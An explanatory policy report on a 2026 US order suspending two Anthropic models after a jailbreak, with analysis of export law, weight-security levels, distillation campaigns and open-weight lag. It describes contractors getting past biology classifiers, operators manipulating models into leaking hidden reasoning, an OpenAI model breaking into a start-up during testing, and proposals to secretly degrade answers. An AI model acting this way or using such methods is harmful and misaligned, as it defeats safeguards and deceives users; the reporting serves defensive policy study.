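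Some critics saw the order as a punishment. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the same administration, said he could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on one company or extreme hawkishness. He also found it absurd to sell advanced chips to China while denying Britain the best models. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

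Anthropic and the government agreed that somebody should have the power to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic said in its statement on the night of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company complained that this order met none of those conditions. For future cases, it proposed a scale that rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Going by Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's technique would have scored close to zero on the first criterion.

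### A letter to one company

The Commerce Department sent what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Under the Export Administration Regulations, BIS can notify a single company in writing that it now needs a licence for something, without publishing the letter or asking for comments first. BIS, which enforces the regulations, has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before issuing a public rule on the same subject.

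Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found nothing new in the method but called the order's breadth unprecedented. Earlier letters had named particular customers, whereas this one covered every foreign national in the world and applied to a product that had needed no export licence the day before.

The provisions Lutnick cited also fit the order poorly. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, examines them. One was section 744.22 of the regulations, which covers military intelligence users and uses in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter contained no explanation of how a software developer in Canada was connected to military intelligence in any of those countries. The other was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls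 on emerging technologies essential to national security.

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives asked the Commerce Department about both provisions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what the factual basis was for finding a military intelligence risk, and whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires for emerging technologies. They also asked whether models that anyone could download had the same ability.

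Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a partial answer at a hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, because these letters follow a different process from licence applications. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

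### Is using a hosted model an export?

Suppose someone in Paris sends a question to a model in Virginia and receives an answer. The order was lawful only if Anthropic exported something in that exchange. Rozenshtein considers whether the export could be the model's weights, its outputs, or access to the running model.

The weights are the best fit for an export control because they are the technology itself. But they never leave the server, so a control on them would affect Anthropic's foreign employees who handle them, not a user in Paris. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Such a control could therefore have kept some of Anthropic's researchers from repairing the safeguards.

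Outputs do cross the border, and the regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, such as equipment and software for cyberattacks. A working exploit might qualify, and Rozenshtein thinks such outputs are arguably covered. But nearly everything Fable 5 produced was closer to a recipe or a translated contract, which would not qualify. To justify banning all use on this basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed. The letter also named the models rather than any category of output.

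In practice, the order restricted access. For people inside the United States, the legal question is whether letting someone use a model "releases" it to them. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that it probably does not. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A user of Fable 5 sees its answers but not its weights or source code.

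The government could reply that a determined user can extract much of a model's ability by distillation, as Anthropic itself has warned. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a version called object code that people can hardly read. A patient person can reconstruct the source code from the object code, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. Handing over a program therefore doesn't count as a release, and it is hard to see why answering questions should count as one just because the answers can be used for distillation. The comparison isn't perfect, since distillation may be easier and more valuable than reconstructing source code, but the regulations as written favour Anthropic.

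Earlier official guidance also favours it. The 2009 BIS opinion put renting out computing power outside the rules because the supplier "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted by BSA (2023), a software industry group. In 2014 BIS applied the same reasoning to applications that customers use online without downloading. One question put to BIS for the 2009 opinion was whether a provider had to ask about its users' nationality. If the service is outside the rules, the rules give a provider no reason to ask, which helps explain why Anthropic had never built a system to identify users' nationality.

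BIS wrote those opinions about computing power and ordinary programs, long before any online service could write an exploit on request. They apply only as long as the provider does not export controlled software or technology, a condition that DeButts (2014) includes in a summary of the bureau's advice. The government could argue that a dangerous output is such an export.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the case for the government, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and exist to govern products with both civilian and military uses, such as a leading AI model. The argument has some force given the purpose of export controls. If a foreign intelligence service can use a model to break into a power company, it makes little difference to the victim that the weights stayed in Virginia. *Commerce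 Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes officials as increasingly seeing access itself as the strategically important transfer.

Even if the government has a good reason to hold this power, Congress may not have granted it. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled US technology. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with the First Amendment, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

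The regulations also exempt widely disseminated software, which the Harvard Law Review essay considers a plausible argument for Anthropic. This argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that users of a hosted model receive no software, so it works better as a fallback. If using Fable 5 counts as receiving it, then Anthropic had already released it to the public. The argument would not help with Mythos 5, which only selected partners had used.

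The government could have relied on sanctions law instead, under which the Treasury already bans some cloud services to Russia. But that law protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, so according to the essay it would be an even weaker basis for the order.

No court settled any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company, asked a federal judge in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order, but dropped the lawsuit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The critics have the better reading of the regulations, at least for a ban on all foreign use. That made no difference on the night of 12 June, because Anthropic complied with the order despite disagreeing with it, and a lawsuit takes much longer than 18 days.

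### The control on weights that BIS never enforced

The United States briefly had a rule written for AI models. In January 2025, during the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published its AI Diffusion Rule, which gave model weights their own entry, 4E091, on the list of controlled items. The entry covered weights from training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more. It left out open-weight models because, as Reddie explains, nobody can contain a model's distribution once its developer has published it.

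In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation". The entry stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS removed it in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips, according to Morrison Foerster. A control on weights was therefore still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June, but the government used a different power.

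Entry 4E091 would have been of little use to Lutnick anyway, because it covered moving weights, for example to a data centre in another country, and Anthropic's users were not receiving any. Its removal matters more for American companies that want to host their best models abroad. They no longer face a published rule on the weights, although BIS could presumably send them a letter too.

### What authority remains

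The Commerce Department's letters ending the June order left open the possibility of another. On 26 June Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements and, "at any time", the list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the department reserved the right to restore the requirement if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments or if circumstances changed.

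The official system for new models is voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, and explicitly does not require a licence. At the July hearing, a congressman asked what would make the next company cooperate. Kessler replied that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any company that ignored the order, S&P Global reported.

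Other companies had already noticed, and on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved. A week later, the wider release was still on hold while OpenAI held daily technical talks with officials. One person familiar with the June events told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". That seems fair, although the regime has no published criteria and no deadlines.

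Some members of Congress want to write the power to switch off models into law. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after an OpenAI model broke into a technology start-up during testing. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down leading models after catastrophic incidents, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Lieu had also signed the June letter questioning Lutnick's order.

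### How far the switch reached

The shutdown went well technically. Within one evening, Anthropic removed two models from its own services and Amazon's in every region, while leaving its other models running. Restoring the two models took about a day once the government agreed.

The shutdown was also very broad. Amazon had found a problem with one kind of request, but the order took the model away even from people who were using it to write essays. Because Anthropic hosted the model, it could instead have sent every cybersecurity request to a weaker model while it worked on a repair. The classifier that ended the dispute did much the same thing for a narrower set of requests. The order was so broad because it restricted access by nationality, which is central to export law but which Anthropic had no way to check.

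The shutdown then depended on the company's cooperation. Anthropic kept Fable 5 running through a morning of requests and past a 90-minute deadline, and withdrew it only when it had a legal order. It had strong reasons to obey. It is an American company, it faced criminal penalties, and it had just filed confidentially to go public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Washington would have had much less power over a provider with its staff and servers in another country. The withdrawal also led foreign governments to reassess their reliance on models that Washington could order withdrawn.

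A shutdown also cannot undo earlier use. Anyone who obtained an exploit from Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June still had it on 13 June.

If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the letter three days later would not have affected copies that people had already downloaded. Kimi K2.7, which reproduced everything in Amazon's report, belongs to a series whose Chinese developer publishes its models' weights. It stayed available throughout the 18 days.

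## Can a hosted model be stolen or copied through its outputs?

A competitor can copy some of a hosted model's ability by training its own model on the answers, but it needs a capable model and a supply of chips to begin with. Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model and can run it without the provider's safeguards. Most of the public evidence is about competitors who train on outputs. Anthropic alone has attributed roughly 200 million exchanges with its models to such competitors.

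### Five levels of protection for weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, listed 38 ways to attack a developer's weights. They also proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on the strongest attacker a developer's defences should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
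| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state hacking agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The same agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues thought in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

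The resources listed in the table are probably out of date, because AI now does much of an attacker's work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacktivist, several criminals and a state spy who each ran campaigns against many victims. The company said such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Defences that could stop a ten-person team in 2024 may therefore face attacks of the same quality from one or two people.

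Developers mostly describe their security in their own terms. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a standard meant to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically targeted the company. That is roughly SL3 with weaker protection against insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's levels, but as recommendations for models with particular dangerous abilities, which is not evidence of what the company has achieved. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with encrypted checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and tighter access controls, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. None of the three developers claimed in these statements that it could keep out a determined foreign intelligence service.

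### Slowing the way out

An attacker who breaks in still has to get the weights out, and their size helps the defender. A trillion-weight model takes up about one terabyte, or 10¹² bytes. At 100 megabytes a second, copying it takes

10¹² ÷ 10⁸ = 10⁴ seconds, or just under 3 hours

At 1 megabyte a second, it takes

10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days

A three-hour theft can be over in one night, but a 12-day theft gives the security staff time to notice the traffic and cut it off.

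A provider can set a low limit on outgoing traffic because its customers receive mostly text, which is tiny compared with the model's weights. At about 4 bytes per token, a server that generates 10,000 tokens a second sends out 40 kilobytes a second, and would take more than nine months to send a terabyte. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing traffic with Opus 4, and said it expected to lower them until even a thief who had broken deep into its systems would struggle to copy the weights before anyone noticed.

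The limit on network traffic has to apply to all the servers together, since an attacker could otherwise copy a small part of the weights from each. It also needs exceptions for when the provider moves weights to new servers or to a cloud partner, and those routes need the closest guarding. The limit doesn't prevent someone from physically removing a drive that holds the weights.

### Insiders and other people's copies

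An employee with permission to handle the weights could steal them without breaking in. The usual defences are to give very few people that permission, record what they do, and require a second person to approve any access. Anthropic adopted the two-person rule for its weights in 2025.

Contractors can also be a weak point. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at Anthropic's outside data-labeling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models they had no permission to use. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, the restricted model, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

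Closing the route was enough because the contractors never had the weights. But Anthropic had overlooked the risk from the contractors' platforms, and an attacker trying to steal the weights would look for a similar mistake.

Cloud partners run Claude in their own data centres, so its security depends partly on companies that Anthropic does not manage. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues advised developers to keep weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. That advice conflicts with using partners to serve more customers in more places. Confidential computing, which Google uses for Gemini on customers' premises, eases the conflict by letting partners run the model without being able to read its weights, as long as the hardware protection holds.

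Model weights have leaked after developers gave copies to other people. Meta sent the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later the weights were on a public file-sharing network. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. In both cases the developer had handed over weights that the recipient could read and copy, which hosting is supposed to avoid.

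### How one model learns from another's answers

AI companies routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models. The stronger model is called the teacher, and the one being trained is called the student. The developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts, discards the bad answers and trains the student to reproduce the rest.

During training, the student reads a prompt and the beginning of the teacher's answer, and gives every possible next token a probability. The training process then changes the student's weights to make the token that the teacher actually wrote more likely. In symbols, it reduces

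loss = −Σ log p(next token | prompt, answer so far)

where the sum covers every token in every answer.

The original distillation method, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, trained the student model on the probabilities the teacher model gave to all the possible tokens, including the likely alternatives to the one it chose. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open-weight model Olmo 3, explains in his newsletter, Interconnects, that customers of a hosted model cannot do this because providers do not expose those probabilities, which leaves customers with only the finished text.

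A teacher model can also write practice tasks, clean up existing data, or grade the student's attempts so that the student learns from the scores. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had used Claude as a grader.

Competitors most want the teacher's reasoning, the steps that many models write out before they answer. These steps show how the teacher reached a result, which gives the student much more to imitate. Providers usually hide the reasoning or show only a summary.

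### What the student does not get

The student model never receives the teacher's weights or design, and it must already be capable. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the result depends partly on how many answers the developer can collect and how much computing power the developer has for training.

Copied answers are also a poor substitute for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from its own successes and failures. Lambert points out that the student has to make these attempts itself, and that generating them takes most of the computing power. Even with simpler training on copied answers, researchers have often found that a particular teacher's answers made their student worse, for reasons that were hard to predict.

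Training on a model's outputs does not copy its safeguards either. Claude's classifiers stay on Anthropic's servers, so a student model trained on Claude's answers has no such classifiers unless its developer builds them. It might learn some of Claude's tendency to refuse, but only if the developer leaves refusals in the training data.

A provider can refuse every question about viruses and still contribute to a model that answers them. Anthropic found that distillation could help a student model acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects, because better general reasoning improved the student's performance on nearly everything.

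### Sixteen million exchanges, then many more

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct the 16 million exchanges with Claude that it had traced to resold access. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for just over 150,000. The exchanges concentrated on programming, reasoning and tool use. Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other providers. It matched some of the accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

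Anthropic discovered the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. A competitor can therefore begin learning from a provider's best model almost as soon as the provider sells it to the public.

In June, Anthropic told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Anthropic gave larger figures in its September report. The daily averages below assume that each campaign ran for the whole period.

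| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May–July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These counts come from one company, and not every exchange is a piece of training data. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days and saved at least some of the answers for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its internal systems. All of these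 uses helped the companies, but only some were distillation in the strict sense.

Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only vetted customers could use. This is good evidence that restricting access works against distillation, though it also keeps nearly everyone else from using the model.

### The US agencies' accusation

The US government made its own accusation on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. They called distillation the "core" of the companies' AI development, not merely a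 supplement.

Some details don't fit that claim well. The agencies listed Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the American models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released it in late September 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the dates are wrong. They also listed gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, though it is an open-weight model that anyone can run without sending requests to OpenAI.

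They also said that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 went on sale in June and K3 was out by August, so any Fable data must have come late in K3's development. That data could have improved the finished model, but Moonshot must have built most of K3 without it.

### What 16 million exchanges might cost

A rough estimate shows how cheap the answers are. If each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report produced 2,000 tokens of output, at 4 bytes per token and $15 per million tokens, the output would total 128 gigabytes and cost $480,000. The output length, token size and price are illustrative assumptions, not reported figures.

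16 million × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens

32 billion × 4 bytes = 128 gigabytes

32,000 million-token units × $15 = $480,000

That would buy about 19 H100 chips at $25,000 each. Divided among 24,000 accounts, it comes to $20 and about 5 megabytes of text each. A limit on outgoing data that would stop a thief from taking the weights would not flag this text, because the answers are the product the provider sells.

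The true figure may be much higher. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, because programming tasks produce long answers, and estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. At the same price, these would cost $2.3 million to $6 million, which is still little for a company building a leading model. This would also be a substantial amount of data, since Olmo 3's developers used about 20 billion tokens for the comparable stage of its training.

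Training the student on the answers also takes relatively little computing power. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for every token. For a student that uses 100 billion weights at a time, 32 billion tokens require

6 × 10¹¹ × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.9 × 10²² operations

The chips a Chinese company can rent at one site without triggering the US remote-access rule could do this in about 18 hours, at the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier. With 400 billion tokens, it would take about nine days.

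Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips and therefore strengthens the case for export controls. This is right about the whole process, because the developer needs many chips to build the student model before distillation and for reinforcement learning afterward. But chip controls would barely slow the step in which the student learns from the copied answers.

### How much Chinese progress does it explain?

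China's Ministry of Commerce called the American accusations "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China also threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. DeepSeek had responded to an earlier accusation in September 2025, when *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1. The company's researchers said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, although the web pages used to train its underlying model could have contained some text written by those models.

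Lambert accepts Anthropic's evidence but doubts that it explains very much. He wrote in February that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model and were probably the work of a small team. He thought the volumes for Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve a model, but he did not consider distillation crucial to these companies' later-stage training. Their published research showed that they were very good at reinforcement learning, which they had to do themselves.

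His argument about DeepSeek is now much weaker. By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek sent about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July as in the whole campaign described in February. His point about reinforcement learning still holds because it does not depend on the number of exchanges.

The performance gap between US and Chinese models does not show how much distillation has contributed to Chinese progress. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the American think tank SCSP, compares the two countries' best models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests. The American lead fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, then grew to 9 by November 2025. That growth, in a year when the US agencies say the campaigns were under way, might suggest that distillation was not the main cause of Chinese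 progress, but the gap might have grown even more without it. SCSP warns that convergence does not prove what caused it and that Chinese engineers have made real advances.

Two companies have tested how much a student model gains from being given the teacher's reasoning. Anthropic trained students on material from Claude Opus 4.8 and tested their ability to fix software problems on SWE-bench Verified. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on the research, the student given the full reasoning scored 80.4 percent and the one given only summaries scored 71.8 percent, so the full reasoning eliminated about 30 percent of the failures. OpenAI ran a similar comparison on cybersecurity tests, starting both students from the same model. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the student given the exact reasoning generally scored well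 above the other student.

These experiments are the best evidence that distillation transfers real ability, though both come from companies with an interest in the answer. They measure the advantage of full reasoning over summaries, but not how much of Kimi's or Qwen's ability came from Claude. Only the developer of a Chinese model could measure that, by training the same model with and without the copied data. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure the gain from any one campaign.

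Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day suggests that the company found them useful, but not necessarily very useful, since the answers are so cheap that a developer would buy them for even a modest improvement. Most likely, distillation has helped Chinese companies catch up faster in particular skills, especially programming and tool use, but the agencies have not shown that it is the core of the companies' work.

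### Hiding the reasoning

Providers concentrate on protecting a model's reasoning because they cannot withhold its answers. Claude now summarizes its reasoning, and the full version leaves the server only in encrypted form. OpenAI found in September that outsiders had been obtaining its models' reasoning without breaking the encryption. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who had been manipulating the models into reproducing that reasoning since the first week of July.

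Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore restricted what customers can do with a conversation that contains hidden reasoning. Customers with new Anthropic accounts can no longer edit the messages that come before the reasoning, and OpenAI's service discards the reasoning if a customer edits those messages. Both companies also use classifiers to look for attempts to extract it. Anthropic sets stricter usage limits for accounts that keep trying and, since 24 September, has also charged them for blocked requests.

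Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that such measures cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same range as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. According to O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026), OpenAI tested its models with automated attacks that succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

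These are large improvements, but an attacker can look for the rare method that still works and repeat it. Anthropic caught one company sending more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique. Nearly all failed, and the company built a larger campaign on the few that succeeded. The student model trained on summaries still scored 71.8 percent, so a competitor can learn a lot without the full reasoning.

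Competitors can also move to a less protected model. Zhipu tried to copy Fable 5's hacking abilities but gave up because of the model's safeguards. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought the safeguards on those were weaker. When one provider blocks copying, its rivals may therefore face more attempts, and Anthropic's own older models can undermine the protection of its newest.

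Providers have even less control over conversations that someone has already saved. Anthropic found that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. By the time a vendor offers a transcript for sale, the provider has already delivered the answers and cannot get them back, so it can only try to find the reseller that recorded them.

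### What ordinary users give up

O’Shei objects that hiding the reasoning deprives honest customers of tokens they pay for and need to trace what an agent has done. Reasoning is not a completely reliable account of a model's behaviour, he says, but it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Someone who sees it in time can stop the agent before it deletes a database, for example.

Anthropic acknowledges other drawbacks. Some developers had to rewrite their software to work with the new restrictions. The classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1 percent of harmless requests, but that could still mean up to 1,000 mistakes in every million, and customers now have to pay for blocked requests. Anthropic also gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. At $15 per million tokens, each trillion would have been worth $15 million, so a provider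 has a financial reason to do nothing.

The most troubling proposal for users comes from the three US agencies, which advised companies to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers so that the stolen data would be less useful. Fable 5's short-lived hidden restriction worked similarly. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Lambert called a model that gets less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned". If a classifier mistakes an honest customer for a distiller, the customer can complain about a refusal but has no way of knowing that the provider made an answer slightly worse.

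Marking the text might do less harm. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, by Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, studied ways of rewriting a model's reasoning to make it less useful for training other models, or to leave a detectable signature in any model trained on it. A signature would not prevent copying, but it could help a company prove that a rival had trained on its model's outputs.

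### What the law covers

Proof that a model was copied would matter more if there were a clear penalty for copying it. The White House issued a memorandum on foreign distillation of American models in April 2026. Two months later, Fortune (2026) reported that export controls still did not cover large-scale unauthorized distillation. According to 新智元, OpenAI was asking Congress in November to legislate.

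Just Security recommends using existing powers in stages. The Commerce Department would first add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, so exports to them that are covered by US rules would need a licence. The president would then ban American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training and, if the three companies carried on, bar Americans from doing any business with them. Criminal charges would be hard to enforce against people in China, and it is uncertain whether a model's answers count as trade secrets. China could retaliate by restricting exports of minerals that the United States needs.

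The first stage alone may not accomplish much. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernize China's military, but Anthropic caught the company distilling Claude nearly a year and a half later.

American companies trained their own models on huge amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. In September 2025, Anthropic paid $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books (Fortune, 2026). This history makes it harder for these companies to argue that learning from someone else's text is theft in itself. It does not excuse fake accounts and stolen credit cards, and the companies have a stronger case when they focus on that fraud and on the missing safeguards.

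## How much control is left when similar models can be downloaded?

A provider that keeps a model on its servers can control access only to abilities that no downloadable model has yet. In 2026 the best open-weight models were mostly three to seven months behind the best hosted ones, depending on the ability and who measured it. A provider can expect to control access to a new ability for roughly that long. After that, a customer it has banned can download a substitute. By then the provider will usually have a stronger model, so it will still control access to some newer abilities.

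### How researchers measure the lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used its Capabilities Index to measure how far open-weight models lagged behind the best models from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The time since that date was the lag, which averaged four months.

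The average depends heavily on the words "not significantly better." Because scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If Epoch had required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the average would have been six months.

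*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer figure, based on a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A hosted model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day because nobody released a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the lag on this measure would have been nearly twice as long if Chinese developers had kept their weights private.

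Estimates also depend on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong forum post analyzing 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Epoch suggests that open-weight developers may tune their models harder to the public tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, made a similar complaint about an earlier Moonshot model, whose published scores all came from running it at maximum effort. Raschka put that model 95 days behind at release, while Mowshowitz's best guess was six months.

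All these figures compare models that the public can use. The leading companies have stronger models they have not released, so downloadable models are further behind the best existing model than the figures show.

The lag does not seem to be heading reliably towards zero. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task a model can complete, in terms of the time a skilled person would need. Mozilla put the lag at 4.4 months. It also found that the manageable task length was doubling every 5.5 months for hosted models and every 3.9 months for open-weight ones. Hosted models were therefore ahead by

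4.4 ÷ 5.5 = 0.8 doublings, or a factor of 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

Open-weight models were gaining on the leading models by 1/3.9 − 1/5.5 ≈ 0.075 doublings a month, and at that rate they would catch up in about eleven months. But they improve quickly partly because their developers can learn from the models ahead, through distillation and other methods, and that advantage shrinks as the gap closes. Epoch's own estimate of the gap rose slightly, from three months for the period up to October 2025 to four months in 2026.

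### Coding, hacking and other abilities

An average over many tests hides large differences between abilities. Doubleword's *Prediction*, a software vendor's analysis from June, covered 18 benchmarks and found that the lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other tests had grown. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a visual reasoning test in which models look at photos of half-built IKEA furniture. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as did Epoch in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

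| Ability | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule | Epoch AI, January–May 2026 |
| Overall score | 3 | Raschka, December 2026 |
| Length of task | 4.4 | Mozilla, September 2026 |
| Coding | 1–2 | Doubleword, June 2026 |
| Visual and spatial reasoning | 7 | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| Hacking | 4–7 | AISI, July 2026 |
| Hacking | 6–7 | Barry, October 2026 |

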